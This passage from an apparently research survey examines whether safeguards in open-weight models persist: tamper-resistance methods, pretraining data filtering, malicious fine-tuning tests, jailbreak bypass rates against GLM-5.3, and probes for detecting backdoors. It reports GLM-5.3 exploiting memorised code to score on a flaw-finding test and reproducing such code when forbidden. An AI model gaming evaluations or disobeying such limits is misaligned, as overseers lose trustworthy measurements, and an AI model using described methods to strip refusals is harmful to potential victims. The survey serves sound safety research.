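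Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special tamper defence, came first with 0.358. A Llama 3 model defended by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. That 0.005 gap is too small to mean anything, since varying the number of examples per update changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. TAR came last with 0.145, or 0.161 according to the paper's text. It got 91.7% of the hazardous questions wrong on average, although guessing would get only about 75% wrong. The model had probably stopped giving valid answers, so its high error rate, which counts as safety, reflects a breakdown more than a lack of hazardous knowledge.

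The integral exposes such a collapse but measures delay poorly. A model that gets 40% of the hazardous questions wrong throughout the attack and 80% of the general questions right scores 0.32, as much as the best of the defended Llama models. Yet it doesn't delay the attacker at all, and it is the kind of model an attacker wants. A closer measure of delay would be the number of updates before hazardous knowledge passes a fixed limit while capability is still above a fixed floor.

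The evidence for current defences is strongest when the attack is weak or the fine-tuning is harmless. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack of at most 64 updates, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. Booster, tuned for this attack, reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the raw Llama-3-8B. TAR remained largely effective after one kind of harmless fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

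A paint manufacturer might therefore be able to tune a TAR-protected assistant on its letters without undoing the constraint. This is not guaranteed, because Qi and colleagues also used harmless texts when they restored a TAR-protected model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the tuned model may perform poorly if a user's data happens to include material on the restricted subject.

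## Experiments that leave dangerous knowledge out of training

Fine-tuning undoes refusals and most unlearning because the knowledge is still in the weights, so an attacker only has to get the model to use it again. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to find the right texts and do more training to teach it. Leaving knowledge out of training should therefore hold up longer than training a model to refuse, though how much longer depends on how much the model has to learn and how hard the texts are to get.

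To test whether filtering works, researchers need two models trained in the same way, one with the dangerous material and one without. If filtering works, the filtered model should know less about the dangerous subject and about as much about everything else. Fine-tuning it on unrelated text should not restore the missing knowledge, since that text doesn't contain it. Fine-tuning it on the dangerous subject should close the gap with the unfiltered model only slowly, even under the strongest attack researchers can find.

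### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used the biology questions in WMDP as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because these cover subjects close to biological weapons but are fairly harmless.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on these subjects. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which estimated how likely each one was to concern the unwanted subjects. Because the classifier processed few documents, building and running the whole filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

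In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier then restores many of the harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that skips the classifier and discards everything the list flags, which was about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those in a shorter final phase.

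| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options judged separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The multiple-choice figures leave out 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original test, which included those questions. When the filtered models had to judge each option without seeing the others, they did about as well as guessing, so some of their remaining multiple-choice score probably reflects test-taking tricks. The filters had little effect on the models' general ability.

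For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful texts. They then fine-tuned all the models on scientific papers about the hazardous subjects, for up to 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences. When they fine-tuned on encyclopaedia articles instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The encyclopaedia result is better evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because unrelated training had restored what RepNoise and TAR were supposed to have removed.

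O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the filtered training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the trained model's score on hazardous biology.

### How much of the delay comes from ignorance

The number of updates an attack needs also depends on how the weights are scaled. Rosati and colleagues attacked the unfiltered and strictly filtered Deep Ignorance models again, with only 293 updates. On questions not used in the fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the filtered one 45.3%. Rescaling some of the filtered model's weights, without changing its outputs, raised its score to 54.0%. An opposite rescaling of the unfiltered model lowered its score to 42.7%, below the filtered model's, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous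 material.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account, which is a stronger claim than these results support. An attacker would use the version of each model that recovers fastest, and a rescaling that speeds up the filtered model might speed up the unfiltered one too. Even without rescaling, the unfiltered model finished six points ahead of the rescaled filtered one, although the gap is uncertain with three runs of each. The attack was also much shorter than 10,000 updates. The retest does show that slow recovery alone does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

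The quality of the filter matters as well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because harmless documents often contain passages on the unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages, for example. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

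The differences were smaller when the models were fine-tuned on medical papers. To match the unfiltered model, the largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, while the best token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. A document filter therefore doesn't always give the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. During pretraining, they regularly inserted an update that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. At 1.03 billion parameters, a model protected by filtering alone needed training on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one novel, to match the unfiltered model's predictions of such papers. With suppression, it needed 2.09 million. The twentyfold improvement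 is large, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Matching predictions is probably easier than matching knowledge, since a model can improve its predictions partly by learning how medical papers are written.

The results are worse for models trained on biological sequences than for those trained on text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left some viruses out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that 50 fine-tuning updates, which took less than one GPU-hour, undid the exclusion by one measure. The model then predicted the sequences of a viral species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. That species was missing from the fine-tuning data too, but the model had learned enough from related species. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering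 in Protein Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored nearly all of the lost performance, although larger models needed more computation.

A small gap in a model's knowledge may be easy to fill if the model knows related material. Similarly, Casper and colleagues say in their review that filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific or engineering domain, but not when it removes a niche topic.

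### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering works only on the texts that the filter catches. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They divide the weights into two groups,

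$$\theta = (\theta_{\text{keep}}, \theta_{\text{remove}}),$$

and handle each text according to its label. Texts labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject update only $\theta_{\text{remove}}$. For texts labelled as safe, the software sets $\theta_{\text{remove}}$ to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Texts with no confident label update everything. When training ends, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{remove}}$ to zero permanently and releases what remains.

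The method can still work when some labels are missed because, once the removable weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly update those weights too. To measure how much leaks into the other weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the other weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. Smaller models leaked more, so larger ones may leak less.

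They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's original performance took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. With two ordinary filters, one of which also removed related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, it took 85 million and 92 million. Confining knowledge therefore lasted about as long as filtering it out. The model lost less knowledge of the related subjects than under the stricter filter, but confinement required about 5% more computation.

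These token counts can't be compared with those in *DETER*. A single update in the Wikipedia experiment used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed in total. Glarou and Jaggi had searched for the attack that used the fewest tokens. Without a similar search, a claim that a model withstands millions of tokens means little.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into designated experts that the developer can delete. But it starts with a model that already has the knowledge and does not update the parts that process every token, so any hazardous knowledge stored there might survive the deletion.

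*Deep Ignorance* used the largest models in any of the text experiments, with 6.9 billion parameters, but leading open-weight models are many times larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as model size increased, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few texts a filter misses.

### Search tools

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of defences worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

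O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right page can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is good when the attacker needs one fact, but weaker when a model can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds, because the attacker then gains the model's reasoning, which filtering is designed to preserve. The missing-knowledge constraint is therefore strongest for information that is hard to find or needs an expert to interpret.

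### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has also failed in ordinary language models. Casper and colleagues report that one version of it was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that filtering has done little to give models lasting protection against simple tendencies such as toxicity.

Safety pretraining tries to shape such tendencies by changing a model's training data, for instance by removing toxic text or marking it as toxic. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained in this way in 2025. Versions trained on filtered data were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could also make them misbehave. Maini and colleagues had already found that filtering sometimes made models easier to manipulate through prompts, and suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour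 to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. A few examples are enough to show a model how to be insulting with ordinary words, but not enough for it to work out the result of a particular laboratory experiment. This would explain why removing toxic text fails and removing virology papers works, though nobody has tested both on the same models with the same attacks.

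A model that knows little about a subject can still be trained to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Rathi and Radford suspect that it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model filtered by document rather than by token refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

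Computer security is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Someone who can recognise a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. O'Brien and colleagues could discard 8% of their documents without much effect on general ability, but a filter that removed knowledge of software flaws would probably make a coding model worse at writing secure code. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

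### The price of the missing data

An attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge has to pay for both computation and data:

$$C = ph + d,$$

where $p$ is the price of a GPU-hour, $h$ is the number of hours, and $d$ is the cost of finding and preparing the texts. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Training one of the models from scratch took 15,632. At an assumed price of \$3 per GPU-hour, the attack costs about \$100 in computation and starting over costs about \$47,000.

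The data for the attack may cost much more than the computation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good fine-tuning texts could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If $d$ is \$50,000, altering the filtered model costs about \$50,100 and training a new one about \$96,900. Making fine-tuning take ten times as long would raise the cost of altering the model only to about \$51,000. If someone published suitable texts, that cost would drop to \$100.

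The estimate for $d$ is the weakest part of this calculation. O'Brien and colleagues base it on WMDP, which cost more than \$200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the test questions, and the texts came from published scientific papers, so an attacker would mostly be paying for the expertise to choose them. Truly dangerous material could be much harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

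### Confirming that knowledge is absent

A model can score low on a test because it lacks a fact or because it has the fact but doesn't produce it. Rosati and colleagues give an example in which a model with a single weight learns a secret answer, either $1$ or $-1$, and then trains on many examples whose answer is zero. Each later update shrinks the weight by the same fraction but never changes its sign. If every update moves the weight a tenth of the way to its target, the output after 50 later examples is about $0.0005$ or $-0.0005$. Most tests would treat either output as zero, even though its sign still reveals the secret answer.

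An auditor learns more from fine-tuning tests such as Deeb and Roger's by also running them on a model trained the same way but on unfiltered data. Outsiders rarely have such a model because producing it requires a second training run.

With access to the training data, an auditor could look for the dangerous material directly instead of trying to elicit it from the model, but still could not be sure that the model was ignorant of it. The main training set for *Deep Ignorance* contained about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand were relevant, a filter that caught 98% of those would still miss about 8,200. The model might also learn much of the subject indirectly from the remaining texts. Rosati and colleagues point out that leaving out a dataset makes the weights independent of that dataset, but not of everything that can be learned about the same task from other sources. The auditor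 would also need proof that the developer had trained the model on those data and no others, which a hash of the finished model file can't provide.

Developers currently disclose far less than such an audit would need. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues found that model cards, the documents that describe released models, often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computation the filtering took. These omissions make it hard to tell why filtering apparently failed for gpt-oss and worked in *Deep Ignorance*.

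Publishing the documents a filter removes would give attackers something close to the dataset they need. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out. A developer could show such documents to an auditor in confidence and publish the filter's error rates, the share of data it removed, and the results of fine-tuning attacks on small models trained with and without filtering.

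## Worst-case tests of released models

A developer that cannot show that a constraint will persist can plan for its failure instead. The developer assumes that someone will remove every safeguard, builds the most dangerous version of the model it can, and measures what that version can do. If the results are tolerable, it releases the model. For example, the company behind the chemistry assistant would train a copy to be as useful as possible to a poisoner, then check whether the copy helped a poisoner more than a textbook and a search engine would. If it did not, it would matter little whether the assistant still refused to help poisoners after an afternoon of fine-tuning.

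Let $K(\theta)$ be a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks, and $k$ the highest score the developer will tolerate. With $\mathcal{A}$, $c$ and $B$ as in the definition of persistence, the developer wants to know whether

$$K_{\max} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A},\; c(a) \le B} K(a(\theta_0)) \le k.$$

Refusals don't appear in this condition. But the developer can try only some of the possible modifications, so even if the score is accurate, the real worst case, $K_{\max}$, may be worse than the measured one. The developer therefore needs a margin between the measured score and $k$. The size of that margin should depend on how much better an attacker might do than the testers did.

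### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss and published the results in August 2025 in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model web access, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For computer security, the team let the model write and run programs and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text.

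This attack is far more ambitious than most of those in the tampering experiments. Training on ten harmful examples can stop a model from refusing, but it teaches the model almost nothing. OpenAI's training rewarded the model for succeeding, so it could also make the model more capable. With web access, the model could also look up facts it lacked.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with closed and open-weight models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High" for both biology and computer security. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's risk policy requires stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss may have marginally increased biological capability compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI writes that these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

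The comparison with o3 supports the absolute claim that gpt-oss is below the danger threshold, since o3 is more capable and was rated below it. This holds only if OpenAI set the threshold in the right place and its tests measure what a real attacker needs. The rating must also describe what o3 can do by itself, because OpenAI could watch for misuse of o3 on its own servers, but nobody watches a downloaded copy of gpt-oss.

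Comparing a model with other open-weight models measures its marginal risk. This is a reasonable test for a single release but a poor rule for a whole industry, because each more capable model that passes raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the best open-weight model available, each step is small, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the first developer's baseline.

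### Assumptions about the attacker

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. They consider such tests necessary, but the general weaknesses they find in tampering tests also apply to OpenAI's tests. Results can change with the training settings, the way testers elicit an ability, and the kind of modification, and no existing set of tests covers the full range. OpenAI imagined an attacker who collects tasks and trains the model on them by reinforcement learning. Another attacker might merge the model with a specialised one, or train it on the outputs of a stronger one.

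OpenAI probably trains models better than a criminal group does and has more computing power, so in those respects its test simulated a stronger attacker than a criminal group would be. But attackers can keep working for years, whereas a company tests for weeks or months before a launch. An attacker with a laboratory background may also have better training material than a software company can assemble.

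OpenAI had a stake in the result of its own test, because it wanted to release gpt-oss and was judging whether it could. Tamper defences such as TAR did worse when outsiders repeated the developers' tests. Those results concern safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but they are a good reason for someone other than the developer to repeat a test with a reassuring result. Anyone with the money can now repeat OpenAI's test, since the weights are public, but a worse result would come too late to stop the release.

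### GLM-5.2, tested as it came

Open-weight models have become much more capable since gpt-oss. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The assessment was done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US government's standards institute that evaluates AI models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so no filter on Z.ai's side affected the results.

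GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking, all of which had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most requests when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench. In these tasks, the model is given a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. The model refused none of these tasks, over as many as 300 turns each. Its refusals therefore depended heavily on whether a request sounded criminal.

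GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not accuracy, so a wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as an equally detailed correct one.

All of these tests used prompts alone. CAISI did not test a copy with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, measured as the share of milestones reached toward full control. Removing its refusals would probably have added little to that score, because the model did not refuse the exploit tasks. Further training on similar tasks, like the training OpenAI gave gpt-oss, might have raised it considerably. The 21.4% is therefore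 a fair estimate of what the model could do as released, but a lower bound on what a specially trained copy could do.

Several closed models scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57.2%. A comparison like OpenAI's would have favoured releasing GLM-5.2, because more capable models were already on sale. But those models came with filters, which CAISI had to get switched off before it could measure their full ability.

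### Z.ai delays a release

When Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delay on safety grounds.

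Z.ai had reason to be careful, because it had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, through practice in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported at the launch that, by Z.ai's own measurements, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

Z.ai described three protections: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Screening and monitoring work only on Z.ai's hosted service. So does the "trusted access" programme, through which Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

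*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model's 320 billion parameters after two weeks of evaluation with its partners. The MIT licence it chose permits practically any use or modification.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published on 29 September, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper also cites a 17 September assessment by CAISI, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

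*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's capability results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. These figures look much lower than CAISI's because Anthropic counted only finished exploits, while CAISI gave credit for every milestone. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. In a separate session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day on a test copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision from an Anthropic researcher. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

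Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models, and evidence that a free competitor is dangerous strengthens the case for paying for a guarded one. The comparison of safeguards calls for particular caution, since Anthropic chose the attacks and had presumably hardened its own models against simple ones. The exploit counts are harder to dismiss as marketing, because a freely downloadable model scored almost as high as one that Anthropic had held back as too dangerous for general release. Two other organisations also found a large jump in ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

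The other was Irregular, a security company that had the model, with its officially released weights, attempt 13 simulated attacks in October. Each attack had several dependent steps, such as using a foothold in one application to reach other machines on a network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result from an open-weight model.

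Counting success as "at least once" makes sense when an attacker can tolerate failed attempts. But the result depends on the number of tries, and someone attacking a real network may not get many before the owner notices.

Irregular also found a reason why capability scores can be too high. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model drew on original code memorized during training, which let it spot what the testers had changed. An attacker looking for an undiscovered flaw has no clean original to compare with, so part of the measured skill would not carry over. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memorized code is stored in the weights. The model also repeatedly reproduced memorized code when Irregular had forbidden it to.

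For a decision about release, the exploit results matter more than the bypass rates. In a hosted service, a bypass rate of 64% rather than 5% indicates weak safeguards, but in a downloaded model the rate mostly determines whether a casual user needs to alter the weights. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about \$1,200. Even if the model had resisted every prompt, a determined attacker could have spent that sum and obtained the full 50 exploits in 410 attempts.

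These findings do not settle whether the release was tolerable. Anthropic restricted its model and Z.ai published its own, although the two had similar measured ability, at least in building complete exploits. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but grant that defenders can also benefit. Z.ai made that benefit its main argument and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. The two companies disagree about $k$, which measuring $K$ cannot resolve.

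### Zero failures in $n$ trials

Anthropic's attacks never succeeded against its own safeguarded models, and GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program in the 100-task test. A count of zero is easy to over-read. Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability $p$ and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

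$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. With 300 trials and no success, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials.

If Anthropic had attacked a Claude model 100 times without success, for example, the true success rate could still be almost 3%. An attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The operator of a hosted service can notice the failed attempts and close the account, but only the attacker sees them on a private copy of an open-weight model.

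The same arithmetic weakens the comparison between GLM-5.2's zero and GLM-5.3's 4%, a rise that Vonk writes Anthropic read as the crossing of a threshold. If each model tried each of the 100 tasks once, GLM-5.2's true rate could have been nearly 3%, and chance alone would produce a gap this lopsided about 6% of the time. The ExploitBench result is better evidence of a real change because it has many more successes. The gap between 50 and 56 successes out of 410, however, could easily be due to chance, so the two models may be equally good at this task or either may be slightly better.

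The formula also assumes that trials are independent. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, so Anthropic's 410 attempts were presumably ten at each. A model that cannot exploit a flaw may fail all ten times, so ten attempts at one flaw are much less informative than one attempt at each of ten flaws. Similarly, 300 rewordings of one forbidden request are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones.

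The most serious limitation, which remains even when trials are independent, is that the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the tester's distribution, and an attacker can use others. If exactly one of 10,000 possible attacks works, and it works every time, a tester who picks 300 at random has a 97% chance of missing it. A tester who misses it will report a success rate below 1%, which is true because the average across all 10,000 is 0.01%, but an attacker who finds the working attack will succeed every time.

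Evaluators can narrow this gap by searching for effective attacks rather than sampling them at random, as CAISI did when it kept the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model. However, the $3/n$ bound on the attacker's chances assumes random sampling, so it no longer applies after a search. Evaluators can then report only the best attack they found and how much effort they spent looking for it.

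### Why the verdict expires

A published model's score $K$ can change even though its weights don't, because it also depends on the software around the model, the instructions it receives and the time it has to work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a short instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out the answer. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 finished 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 105 in two. A tester who had skipped the instruction or stopped after two hours would have underestimated what the model could do.

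Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a few examples and letting it reason in repeated steps can raise its ability well beyond what its developer advertised, and that researchers poorly understand this untapped ability in open-weight models. OpenAI's testers had only the web tools and coding environments available in 2025. Someone who attacks gpt-oss today can connect it to better ones and train it on text written by much stronger models.

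Computing power also gets cheaper, so a fixed sum buys a larger attack over time. If its price halved every two years, an attack that cost \$1 million when a model came out would cost \$250,000 four years later. A developer that set $B$ at \$500,000 would be correct to exclude the attack at release, but the attack's cost would fall to $B$ after two years.

A finding that a released model adds risk can also become outdated. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, then scored 32% on ExploitBench in a CAISI assessment published by its parent institute, NIST. By September, GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Once a more capable model is freely available, an attacker gains little from the older one, so the older model's marginal risk shrinks even as its absolute capability grows. Comparisons with closed models also become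 outdated quickly, because leading open models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A company that hosts its model can retest it every few months and tighten the controls if the results get worse. A developer that releases open weights can use a bad retest to warn defenders and inform the next release, but it has to allow for better attack tools before the first download. The margin below $k$ must therefore cover both the best attack the testers missed and several years of improvement in tools. OpenAI's abstract includes no figure for this allowance, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how good the tools of 2029 will be.

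### What staged release can settle

A developer can learn more before releasing a model openly by widening access in steps. Casper and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between a closed model and an open one. In the simplest, a small group of testers uses the model first. A developer can also let customers fine-tune the model through an API and monitor what they do with it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer rehearsing an open release this way will usually not want to restrict the data customers train on, so that it can see realistic misuse while it can still respond.

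Other arrangements withhold part of the model from users. In a split deployment, users run some layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and can do so easily for small models. The model also runs more slowly because the two sides have to exchange data for every token. Encrypting the weights so that a model can run without revealing them is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

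Early access is a good way to find ordinary defects. Partners can check whether the model follows instructions, whether its refusals obstruct legitimate work, and how well it performs for experts who did not build it. With a model like GLM-5.3, they can also find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have the same tool. Two weeks is a short time to do this. Anthropic's partners had about five months with Mythos Preview before Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

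Early access is much less informative about malicious use. Z.ai chose partners it trusted, so they poorly represent the people who would later download the model. Few of them had any reason to spend a month modifying it to cause harm. This is the distribution problem again, and a longer trial with the same partners wouldn't solve it. A developer would have to pay a skilled team to attack the weights directly, let the team retrain them, and give it enough time to keep trying after several methods fail.

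A stage also works as a test only if some result would stop the next stage. Z.ai announced the delay and the approximate release date together, before its partners had finished. It named no score at which it would have kept the weights private, though it might still have acted on an alarming result. If a developer published such a limit in advance, along with the attack budget behind its tests, outsiders could check its release decision against them.

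The timing of the tests matters as much as their content. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost three weeks after the date Z.ai had set for releasing the weights, and Anthropic and Irregular published theirs later still. Defenders could use all three assessments, but they came too late to affect the decision to release.

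## Audits that look inside the model

A test that uses only prompts can miss a behaviour if no tester types its trigger. An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal computation as it produces an answer. If someone had planted a backdoor in the chemistry assistant, it might have left traces in the weights or activations that an auditor could find without knowing the trigger.

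Users of a chat service can send the model messages and read its replies. Someone who has downloaded the model can record its activations at every layer, change them mid-computation and see how the answer changes. They can force a reply to begin with words the model would not have produced, or make the model write the user's side of a conversation. If they also have an earlier version, they can compare the two weight by weight. With a closed model, usually only the developer and the auditors it invites can do most of this.

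### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, an auditor collects texts with labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", runs each text through the model and records the activations $h$ at one layer. A standard fitting procedure then finds a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the harmful texts and close to 0 for the others. For a new text, the probe outputs a single number. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes $h$ anyway.

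In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. They tested the probes on jailbreaks absent from the training data, and on harmless tasks wrapped around harmful-looking text, such as finding synonyms for the key words in a dangerous request. The probes were nearly perfect even on these.

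A probe gives misleading results when the two groups of texts differ in some irrelevant way. Smith and colleagues had taken their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, and they found differences in formatting, such as requests that ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect these differences instead of harm, so they removed them before running the comparison.

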